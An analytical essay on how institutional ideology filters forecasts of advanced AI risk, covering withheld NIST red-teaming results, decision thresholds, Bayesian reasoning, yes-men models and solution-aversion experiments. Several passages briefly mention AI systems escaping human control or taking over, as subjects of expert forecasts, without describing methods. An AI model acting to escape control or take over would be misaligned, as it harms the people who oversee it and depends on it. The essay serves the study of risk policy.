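# How institutional ideology filters forecasts of advanced AI risk

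## What counts as filtering a forecast

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to bypass the safeguards of leading AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence, did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). One participant wrote in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written its report, that the date was January 2025, and that readers could draw their own conclusions.

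The report may have been withheld for political reasons, since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 with a programme of deregulation. But a careful agency might withhold a catalogue of working attacks on commercial AI systems under any president. Politics or security could also explain the government's reported decision in 2026 to stop publishing evaluations of AI models, which *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) sets in a security context.

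Decisions about advanced AI rely heavily on prediction because the worst harms that experts discuss, such as people losing control of AI systems altogether, have not happened, so there are no statistics on them. Forecasters have to estimate these harms, and other people, usually inside organisations with their own aims, decide what to do with the estimates.

A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event is, or when it will happen. An assessment is an expert body's report on a risk and may contain forecasts, test results or both. The NIST document contained test results. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI capabilities and risks in general and makes no policy recommendations. Independent experts write it with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

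An institutional commitment is a policy aim or value that an organisation holds before it sees the evidence. Deregulation is one example. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Precaution is another, and a charity founded to prevent AI disasters holds it as firmly as any ministry holds to growth. There is nothing improper about having such commitments, since voters elect governments for them.

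Filtering happens when an institution's commitments, rather than the quality of the evidence, determine which forecasts people produce, pass on, believe or respond to. Whether the forecast was good does not matter to this definition. A ministry that buries a forecast because it dislikes the implications is filtering, even if the forecast was bad. Rejecting a sound forecast because of an honest technical mistake is an error, but not filtering. A safety organisation that circulates only the frightening forecasts is also filtering.

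### Five places to lose a forecast

1. Nobody commissions it. An agency that does not want an answer can decline to pay for the question. Kraus notes that the British government's AI testing institute pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, and that after its renaming in 2025 it said it would not focus on bias. That may have been a sensible narrowing of its job. Either way, work that an institute never starts leaves no document for anyone to leak.

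2. Somebody edits or withholds it. The NIST report stopped here. Editing is harder to spot than withholding: a drafter changes "likely" to "possible", or moves a number from the summary to an annex, and the document still comes out on time.

3. Staff do not pass it up. A minister reads two pages, and an adviser chose what went into them. An adviser who knows the minister's opinion of regulation may leave a forecast out without instructions from anybody, sincerely believing that it would waste the minister's time.

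4. Its readers do not believe it. Kraus reports that some Republicans hear the words "AI safety" as a cover for the social policies of the left. Someone who hears them that way may treat any forecast of AI harm as a partisan document.

5. Its readers believe it and do not answer. The official accepts the number, then offers neither a plan nor a reason for not having one. An assessment without recommendations makes this easy, since a government can welcome it and never state which findings it accepts.

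Small losses along this route add up. Suppose researchers could produce 100 alarming forecasts and 100 reassuring ones, all equally well made. At each of the three stages before an official reads anything (commissioning, editing, passing up), an alarming forecast has an 80% chance of getting through and a reassuring one has a 95% chance. The official would receive about 51 alarming forecasts (100 × 0.8³) and 86 reassuring ones (100 × 0.95³). These percentages are invented, but any bias that repeats across stages compounds in the same way. An official who weighs all the forecasts fairly will still be more optimistic than the evidence warrants. An experiment testing that official for bias would find none, which is one reason evidence about individual minds cannot settle what an institution does.

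### The decision threshold

An official can also believe a forecast and reasonably decline to act on it because the downsides of acting are too great. The decision threshold is the probability above which acting on a risk is worth the downsides.

Take a measure that costs 2 (billions of dollars, say) and would avert a loss of 100. If the loss has a 1% chance of happening, doing nothing costs 1 on average, which is cheaper than the measure. If it has a 3% chance, doing nothing costs 3 and the measure pays for itself. The break-even point is 2 divided by 100, or 2%. In general, with a cost C, an averted loss L and a probability p, acting pays when

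p > C / L

A colleague might put the same measure's downsides at 20, because she counts the research it would delay and the ground a rival country might gain. Her threshold is then 20%. If both officials receive a forecast of 10%, each expects the measure to save 10 on average. He acts because he puts the downsides at 2, and she does not because she puts them at 20. They disagree about the policy, but neither is biased, because both believe the forecast.

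Values can legitimately change the threshold, just as prices can. An official who counts the interests of future generations might put the loss at 1,000, which lowers the threshold for the cheap version of the measure to 0.2%. Doubts about whether the measure will work raise the threshold. If it works only half the time, it averts half the loss on average, and the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%.

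This does not excuse every refusal to act. At a forecast of 1% neither official should act, and at 30% both should. If she believes the 30% forecast and still refuses, a cost of 20 no longer explains her refusal, and she should give her colleagues either a higher cost or another reason.

Real cases are hard to judge mostly because officials seldom give numbers. An official who says "the risk does not justify regulation" could believe a 10% forecast and have a 20% threshold for regulating, which keeps his beliefs separate from his preferences. He could equally have let his preferences shape his beliefs and talked himself into a probability of 1%.

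### The test

In the inequality above, dislike of a remedy should affect C, the cost of the remedy, but not p, the probability of the harm. The test for filtering, whatever an institution's politics, is whether its estimate of p changes when only the remedy or the messenger changes.

To apply the test to remedies, a researcher could give two groups of officials the same forecast, telling one that the likely response is a licensing regime for AI developers and the other that it is public money for research. A difference in the groups' willingness to act would not show filtering, because they may see different drawbacks in the two responses. But if the group told about licensing also thinks the harm is less likely, the proposed remedy has affected its estimate of the risk. This is called solution aversion, or doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy.

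If people expect a government to adopt an effective remedy, the harm becomes less likely, and an honest forecaster should lower the estimate. So the question has to state what forecasters should assume about the remedy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives dates on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

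It is harder to test whether a reader is filtering a forecast because of its messenger, since the messenger's identity is often evidence. Giving a forecast less weight because its author seems biased or has a poor record is source discounting, and it is sometimes justified. The AI Futures Project, which published a detailed scenario called AI 2027, is again an example. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on the measurable predictions, the world had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. By July, with more data, the estimate was nearer 75%. A reader who discounted the group's next forecast on those grounds would be responding to evidence, not prejudice. The same reader should also count the group's later error in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a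 factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that pace a chance of less than 4%.

Discounting a forecast becomes filtering when the size of the discount depends on whether the reader likes the source's politics, or when the reader discounts only one side. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in frontier AI development, and a sceptical reader can fairly trust their dates less for that reason. A trade association that finds the risk small also has an interest, because it protects its members. A reader who discounts one for having an interest should discount the other too, or explain the difference.

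Researchers cannot give a real government the same forecast twice under different authors' names. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is to observe what an institution does with unchanged evidence when its leadership changes. The NIST exercise comes close, since the test results were the same before and after the inauguration, but much else changed that month, so the case is only suggestive. The same approach can be used on cautious bodies, by checking whether a campaign group's estimate of a danger rises when the proposed remedy is the one it campaigns for.

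### How far competent forecasts differ

The test is for changes in an estimate because its level reveals very little about filtering. People who study the question closely make forecasts of advanced AI that are decades apart.

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November 2026. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI and keep the best humans in the world, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their biggest single piece of evidence was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself.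 The group's own calculations differ, with one model giving a median date of February 2027 and a simple extrapolation from what staff report about their own productivity giving mid-2028.

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports explicit probabilities. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that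 happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047. Multiplying the experts' answers together gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Some of the gap has innocent causes. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic came out, and its question also depended on price, commercial availability and the panel's own agreement, any of which could delay the date. But some of the gap is real disagreement, because the panel's date is some twenty years later even though its skill bar is lower, since outdoing a 90th-percentile professional is easier than outdoing top experts.

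Experts on the panel also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI lab heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Better measurement does not necessarily close such gaps. METR ran the pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters described in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) because people disagreed significantly about what the available measurements of AI research ability implied.

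All of these are forecasts of capability. None of them is a probability of harm, and treating a date as if it were one is probably the commonest mistake in arguments about who is ignoring whom. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to multiply the chance that a capability arrives by the chance that it then causes the harm. Suppose one person accepts a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 and thinks that such a system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. That makes 1%. Another accepts the panel's 20% by 2039 but thinks that catastrophe would follow half the time, which makes 10%. The person with the later date and the lower chance of arrival is ten times more worried. Of the two, only that person would pay for the measure with the 2% threshold. (The chances of catastrophe are made up for the illustration.)

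Numbers for that second step are scarce, and the experts do not agree on it either. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cautions that expert views vary widely on the likelihood of loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, but they give no percentage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano does forecast harm directly. He sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post that also has a section on the many sceptics. "Potential" is not a probability, so an official with a 2% or a 20% threshold could not apply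 it without asking Christiano for a number. Of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 57.5% expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, but a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 5% chance of a terrible one.

An official who refuses to plan around 2027 therefore agrees with most of a large expert panel, and one who finds 2050 complacent agrees with the AI Futures Project, so rejecting either forecast doesn't prove bias. But forecasts vary so widely that every institution can find a competent forecaster who already agrees with it. An agency that strongly opposes licensing can cite the panel, a campaign for a pause can cite Lifland and colleagues, and either citation is reasonable on its own. How an institution's citations change over time is better evidence of bias. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the institute's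 experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040. An agency that quoted the panel before that revision and stopped afterwards would need to explain why.

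## Why commitments would change beliefs about risk

We can see how a commitment could distort an estimate of risk by first working out what the estimate should be without one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Her department's testers issue a warning with probability 0.8 if a system is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe.

Among 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the testers would warn about 80 of them. The other 900 would be safe, and the testers would warn about 180 of those. Of the 260 warnings, 80 would be right, so a warning should raise her estimate from 10% to 80/260, or 31%. The testers would stay silent about the remaining 740 systems, 20 of which would be dangerous, so silence should lower her estimate to 20/740, or 2.7%.

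Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the same answers in one step:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. A warning is four times as likely when there is danger as when there is none (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so its ratio is 4. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31% again.

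That formula includes neither the cost of the remedy nor anyone's political party. Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have suggested several ways such factors could still affect the result.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that Republicans doubt climate science partly because they dislike the remedies that usually come with it. When the best-known remedy for a problem conflicts with something a person values, such as free markets, doubting the problem is easier than giving up the value. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). Campbell and Kay found the same pattern on the left, where supporters of gun control were sceptical about some evidence on crime.

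If solution aversion applies to AI, someone committed to deregulation would find a loss of control less credible when the proposed response is licensing than when it is a tax break for security research. A supporter of strong competition law would become more doubtful on hearing that the remedy is to let AI companies agree among themselves to slow down. If people's risk estimates stayed the same whatever the remedy, solution aversion would not explain their doubt. People who dislike licensing but accept the risk, and argue only about the cost, are also evidence against this explanation.

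The theory also implies that doubt about a risk should grow after a proposed remedy becomes well known, because people cannot dislike a remedy before anyone has proposed it. A researcher could test this by comparing what a trade association said about AI risk before and after a licensing bill.

### Protecting one's place in a group

Sometimes a belief about a fact marks a person as a member of a group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argued that people then give evidence whatever weight keeps their beliefs in line with their group's. This distorts the likelihood ratio in the formula above. An official whose party regards AI risk as the other side's cause might assign the testers' warning a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 4, and her estimate would stay at 10%.

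Protecting a group identity can look the same as confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by whether it agrees with what they already believe. This happens because the group shaped both their earlier beliefs and their reaction to the new evidence. Kahan separates the two by keeping the evidence fixed and changing what accepting it would mean for the group. If people then weigh the evidence differently, their earlier beliefs cannot be the reason. If they don't, that counts against the identity explanation. Disagreement between two parties doesn't show which explanation is right, even if they move further apart after reading the same report.

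Group identity can affect beliefs about risk even when nobody has mentioned a remedy. It should also divide people on new subjects, where they have no earlier beliefs to confirm, as soon as they work out which side their group is on.

Kahan thinks such reasoning can be perfectly rational for ordinary citizens. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group he belongs to, uses climate change as an example. One person's understanding of the science will not noticeably affect the climate, but falling out with friends over it does that person real harm. Officials such as ministers are in a different position because their mistakes can affect everybody. But the harm may come long after a minister leaves office, while her party can punish her this week. We cannot tell from the theory which consideration will matter more to her.

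Choosing cleverer officials may not help. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) reported that the members of the public who are best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarised on these divisive issues.

### Staff who agree with the boss

An institution's estimate can go wrong even if nobody's private beliefs change. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why employees might tell their supervisors what the supervisors already think. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of her own. An employee can get a better estimate by working hard, and she wants to reward him for that work. But if nobody will ever find out the true number, she can only check whether his answer is close to hers. He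 therefore has a reason to spend his time finding out what she thinks.

Suppose a boss thinks a risk is 2%, her adviser's analysis puts it at 10%, and she gives both opinions equal weight. If he reports 10%, she ends up at 6%. If he plays it safe and reports 6%, halfway to her view, she ends up at 4%. She believes she has consulted an independent expert, but his answer was the average of his estimate and her own.

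If Prendergast's explanation is right, advisers should conform most on questions that nobody can check. They should therefore conform more when forecasting loss of control of AI than when forecasting next month's test scores. If their estimates moved towards a new minister's opinion just as much on both kinds of question, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

Hanson objects that a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last moment, since revealing it destroys her subordinates' reason to work, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. He suggests that this is because bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. In a ministry, that would give every level a reason to let the level below know which answer it wants.

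Others dispute how unavoidable the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get an employee both to work and to tell the truth. Few civil servants have such contracts, and many compete for promotion, which can make the problem worse. In Cummins and Nyman's (2013) model, such contests can turn employees into yes-men, and individual contracts reduce the problem.

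A well-meaning adviser may also tilt his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants nearly what his boss wants but places less value than she does on doing nothing. He recommends the project that will look better to her, even when both would prefer the results of another. An adviser worried about AI might therefore propose a voluntary code because he fears the minister would reject anything stronger, and his advice would look like complacency to outsiders.

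### Choosing who gives the advice

Leaders can also choose staff who already agree with them. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed one with different politics, or both. She cannot check what they tell her.

An adviser who wants a higher figure than the decision-maker does may be tempted to exaggerate, but if she believes him, she may go further than he wants. In the simplest version, with the figure on a scale from 0 to 1, a lone adviser's report moves her decision by 0.25, so exaggerating helps him only if he wants her to end up more than 0.125 above what the evidence supports. If she adds a second, equally well-informed adviser, each report moves her by only 0.2 and the threshold falls to 0.1, which makes it harder for the first adviser to be truthful.

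As the expert's politics move away from the leader's, her best choice therefore changes twice. First she drops the loyal adviser, which gives the expert enough influence to keep him truthful. If the distance grows further, she drops the expert and brings the loyal adviser back. A new leader whose politics are far from her predecessor's may therefore be right to dismiss the most competent people she inherits. Even if this is rational, it is still filtering, because political distance has determined whose forecasts she hears.

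The model applies only to advice that the leader has to take on trust. She has much less reason to dismiss an expert whose results anyone can reproduce. If a new government dismissed testers with reproducible results as readily as it dismissed forecasters, the model would be a poor explanation and simple dislike would be a better one.

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled organisations whose members sincerely fool themselves, unlike yes-men, who know more than they report. Each member of a joint project gets bad news and can face it or ignore it. Facing the news is more painful if colleagues will ignore it and make things worse, because it means accepting the damage they will do. Denial therefore spreads when it harms others. It also spreads downwards, because a leader's decisions affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader.

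What people do with their own money should help distinguish self-deception from yes-man behaviour. Bénabou cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. The managers seem sincerely not to have expected a crash. If they had privately expected one, there would have been little self-deception for Bénabou's account to explain. He acknowledged that, as of 2013, no formal study had examined such self-deception across a whole firm or market, so the evidence for organisations came from case studies and official investigations.

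### What an official should make of silence

In the example of the testers, the department's managers might, for any of these reasons, pass only a quarter of the warnings on to their superiors, choosing them without regard to which are right.

The filter lets 20 of the 80 correct warnings and 45 of the 180 mistaken ones reach the official. Because it passes a quarter of each, her estimate after receiving a warning should still be 20/65, or 31%, which is the same as 80/260.

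When some warnings don't reach her, silence is weaker evidence that a system is safe. She now hears nothing about 935 of the 1,000 systems, including 20 dangerous ones that the testers missed and 60 whose warnings a manager did not pass on. So silence should lower her estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous only to 80/935, or 8.6%.

In terms of probabilities:

- Chance of silence if there is danger: 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.80
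- Chance of silence if there is none: 1 − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.95
- Chance of danger after silence: (0.1 × 0.80) ÷ (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.08 ÷ 0.935 = 8.6%

An official who doesn't know about the filter will still infer 2.7%, less than a third of the right figure. Her estimates would average 4.5% over all 1,000 systems, although 10% of the systems are dangerous.

She could correct for the filter if she knew how strong it was. But if her staff are passing everything up and she assumes that they withhold three-quarters of the warnings, she will stay at 8.6% when she should have gone down to 2.7%.

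Forwarding fewer warnings isn't always filtering. Suppose the managers still forward 65 warnings but judge them well, so that 60 are right and only 5 are wrong. Receiving a warning would then justify an estimate of 92%, and receiving none would justify an estimate of 4.3%. She would be better informed than if she had received only the few warnings that a careless or nervous manager let through. To tell good editing from filtering, she would have to look at a sample of the rejected warnings.

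### Questions that nobody pays for

If nobody commissions the tests, she gets no information about the 1,000 systems, so her estimate should stay at 10%. But she or her successor may later remember that the department never found a problem and forget that it ran no tests.

People who control an agenda or budget can also narrow the question. A study of "harms that AI has caused so far" cannot include a harm that has yet to happen. Alvesson and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, described members of organisations who actively avoid learning about matters relevant to their jobs. *Beyond evidence versus truthiness*, an article on ignorance in policy studies, lists neglect, suppression and secrecy among the causes of ignorance. Intent is hard to prove, though, because all three can leave the same gap in the files.

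If an institution's budget filters research according to its commitments, the gaps in what it funds should match those commitments and shift when its leaders change, even if the research costs the same. Gaps that exist because the research is expensive, or because another body is already doing it, would suggest ordinary budgeting.

The official may also have a good reason not to pay for the testers' work. If her decision threshold is one in three and their warning would raise her estimate to only 31%, no result of theirs could change her decision, so their work would be worth nothing to her. A test would be worth buying at a reasonable price if its warnings were more than 4.5 times as likely when there is danger as when there is none, and this reason would not justify refusing it.

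### Uncomfortable knowledge

The anthropologist Steve Rayner (2012), in *Uncomfortable knowledge*, started from the observation that institutions have to simplify the world in order to act. They leave out most of what people know, and above all whatever contradicts the simplified version. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, lists Rayner's four strategies, from the crudest to the most sophisticated:

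- Denial: the organisation refuses to acknowledge the information. A ministry might leave a warning unopened.
- Dismissal: it acknowledges the information and rejects it as faulty or irrelevant. "Science fiction" would do.
- Diversion: it sets up an activity that distracts attention from the issue, such as a lengthy consultation on something nearby.
- Displacement: it manages a representation of the problem instead of the problem. An AI company might track how many risk forms its staff complete, and stop asking whether its systems are safe.

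(The AI examples are hypothetical.)

Flyvbjerg applied the list to his own experience. He and two co-authors had studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, found average cost overruns of 45% for rail and 20% for roads, and concluded that the projects' promoters were misleading the public. The *Journal of the American Planning Association* accepted the paper. The association's press officer called it very newsworthy and planned a press conference, but his superiors told him to stop because, he explained, they feared "planners will be among the guilty". Flyvbjerg calls this denial. When newspapers covered the study anyway, the association published a comment that described the study as technical and warned against being too analytical, which Flyvbjerg calls diversion.

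Flyvbjerg was a party to the quarrel, and the press officer later gave a different explanation, that the article did not need the association's help to get coverage. Still, the case fits the theory, because the study and the press officer stayed the same while the association's treatment of the study changed once senior people had considered how it would make planners look. The word "belief" has limits here, though, since nothing in Flyvbjerg's account suggests that the press officer stopped thinking the study was good.

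Rayner's list is easy to apply too widely, because almost any reaction short of agreement fits one of its four headings. Even an agency that rejects a bad forecast because it is faulty is "dismissing" it in the ordinary sense. The theory can be tested only by comparing how an institution treats uncomfortable and comfortable findings. If the association had also declined to publicise studies favourable to planners, or if an AI agency rejected equally weak reassuring forecasts, discomfort would not explain their behaviour.

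Cautious institutions also simplify the world. Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, which introduces an issue in Rayner's honour, makes this criticism of climate advocates. It cites research by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who argue that Republicans became more sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to prominent liberal advocates. It suggests that environmentalists preferred to blame a disinformation campaign.

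### Three pictures of AI

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos, each of which gives AI policymakers a simplified version of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments build a global "off switch" for its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks technology and free markets can solve any material problem, and that regulation stands in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) thinks AI will entrench existing inequalities unless the communities it affects gain power over it, including the power to refuse it.

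Three readers might all accept that AI will probably outperform the best human researchers next year and still react differently. One who shares MIRI's picture would see a deadline, one who shares Andreessen's would see good news, and one who shares DAIR's might see a distraction from harms that are happening now. The pictures differ about both what is worth protecting and what is likely, but only differences about what is likely could involve filtering.

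Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts describe the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. This matters for solution aversion because readers who see the danger and the remedy presented as one argument will find it hard to accept the danger while rejecting the remedy.

The study is weak evidence about institutions because it covers only one text for each camp, and people write manifestos to be stark. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policies from the European Union to China, but say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. Beliefs about risk could also shape ideology. Someone who came to think extinction likely after studying the evidence would naturally favour an off switch. To show that a camp's outlook came before its members' beliefs about risk, a researcher would need to know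 what they believed before they joined.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to judge AI by its observable effects and to treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses to test. This commitment can also filter forecasts, because it favours harms that have already happened. They anticipate this objection, pointing to nuclear regulators, who learn from accidents and also model rare disasters. But they concede that the analogy may fail, because an AI catastrophe, unlike past nuclear accidents, might leave no second chance.

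### The case for innocence

An institution that barely reacts to a warning may have weighed it correctly. Kahan gives a made-up example in which everyone gives a study on climate change the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne's probability that climate change is real rises from 33% to 60%, while Rita's rises from 1% to 3%. In a survey asking who thinks climate change is probably real, Daphne would look like a convert and Rita like a stubborn denier, although both treated the evidence identically. Ron stays at 9% because he had already read the study. For the same reason, a review of published research should hardly move an official who has kept up with the literature.

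Distrust of the source is another innocent explanation, and it can look a lot like bias. Researchers have seen voters like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him, and some have called this motivated reasoning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) showed that distrust can produce the same effect in a model of rational voters.

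This example of source discounting adds two sources to the testers, a campaign group that nearly always warns and a trade association that nearly always reassures. The official starts at 10% for each source, and the frequencies are invented.

| Source | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
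| Campaign group | 95% | 76% | 12% | 2.3% |
| Trade association | 24% | 5% | 35% | 8.2% |

The official is right to barely change her estimate after the campaign group's warning, since the group would probably have issued one anyway. For the same reason, she should barely change it after the association's reassurance. If she hears both, they cancel out and her estimate should return to 10%. If she instead moves from 10% to 12% after the warning alone, but from 10% to 2.7% after the reassurance alone, she is treating the association as if it were as reliable as the testers. Unless she can show that the association has a better record, she is filtering the evidence. A safety charity filters in the opposite direction when it dismisses every industry study and fully accepts every alarming one.

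The table also provides a second test of whether an official is correcting for bias. A source's bias makes its expected messages weaker evidence and its unexpected messages stronger evidence. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argued that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A warning from the trade association should therefore count for more than one from the testers. An official who discounts the association's reassurances and also dismisses its warnings isn't correcting for bias.

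This also makes it sometimes reasonable to listen mainly to one's own side. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advice that leans towards what she already favours. For example, a warning from the testers would leave the official with a threshold of one in three at 31%, and she would do nothing. A warning from the association would take her to 35%, and she would act. It is therefore defensible for her to consult only the association, provided that she does act when it warns her.

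The hard part is estimating how biased a source is. Kahan describes someone who is sure that humans are not warming the planet, reads the opposite view from the US National Academy of Sciences, and concludes that its members are not experts. This is consistent with Bayes' theorem, which does not specify where likelihood ratios come from. A source that contradicts something well established is probably unreliable, but a person who judges every source by their existing beliefs can never discover that those beliefs are wrong.

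Readers can correct for ideology by judging sources on questions whose answers both sides can check, and discounting them by the amount of their error. Progress in 2025 was about 65–75% as fast as the AI Futures Project predicted, so a reader could stretch the group's next one-year forecast to sixteen to eighteen months, but would need more evidence to ignore it altogether.

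## Experiments on the public, officials and politicians

Campbell and Kay tested solution aversion by pairing the same climate forecast with different policies. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. Some participants evaluated a carbon tax or other government regulation, and others a free-market policy, such as one based on innovative green technology.

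Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that 55% of Republicans who read about a free-market remedy believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with only 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the remedy. Participants were judging the forecast itself, so the two Republican groups differed on how likely the harm was, not just on the drawbacks of acting.

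Campbell and Kay's three experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate experiment, a 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from roughly 13 to 53 points. The effect is probably not due to chance, but it could easily be half as big.

Before the experiments, Campbell and Kay asked people about climate change. About 60% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats agreed with the science, according to The NESS's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. The questions differed between the two studies, but Republican agreement in the experiment was close to that 60% when markets were mentioned (55%) and far below it when regulation was mentioned (22%). Mentioning regulation may have put Republicans off more than mentioning markets won them over.

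The other two experiments covered lung-damaging air pollution and violent home break-ins instead of global warming. In the first, the strongest supporters of free markets accepted the science more readily when it came with a market-friendly remedy. In the second, supporters of gun control rated break-ins as a less severe problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. Supporters of gun rights leaned slightly the opposite way.

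### What else could explain the gap

Someone who expects a remedy to work should expect less of the harm, but that can't explain the Republicans' answers. A Republican who trusts markets and distrusts regulation should have forecast less warming after reading about green technology and more after reading about a tax. The Republicans did the reverse, so their expectations about the remedies may have hidden part of the effect.

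Distrust of the source is a better rival explanation. A Republican who sees a forecast presented with a carbon tax may guess that an activist wrote both, and trust the forecast less. This source discounting might be reasonable. To separate it from dislike of the remedy, a researcher would have to ask participants what they think of both the author and the danger.

*Controversy matters* provides half of such a design. It describes an experiment in which people read a newspaper article by a scientist called Dr. Wilson about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only gave information. In another he also called for laws to warn the public, and in another for laws that would regulate and mandate solutions. The participants then answered questions meant to show how his advocacy affected his credibility. If the same people also estimated the danger, a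 researcher could see whether lower estimates went with a lower opinion of the scientist.

### Later tests

Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, ran four more experiments on issues that liberals and conservatives did not initially disagree about. When the researchers paired an issue with a liberal or a conservative remedy, the two sides started to disagree about how much the issue mattered. People played down a problem when they disliked its remedy and exaggerated it when they liked the remedy. The researchers call this exaggeration solution attraction. Part of the cause seems to be a belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense.

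If this holds for AI, the first remedy people hear about could determine which side takes a forecast seriously. Solution attraction is also the form of filtering to look for in organizations that campaign for a pause or a licensing law, because they already favor the remedy.

These experiments are weaker evidence of filtering than the climate experiment because they measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved. Priority can reasonably depend on the remedy, since there is little point in giving a problem more attention if the only proposed remedy would make matters worse. Two of the three researchers also ran the 2014 experiments, so this is not an independent replication.

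A much larger project gives reason to doubt that any short text changes many minds. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell, tested the ten most-cited messages about climate change on 13,544 Americans. A journal had accepted their plan before they ran the study, which left them little room to select flattering results.

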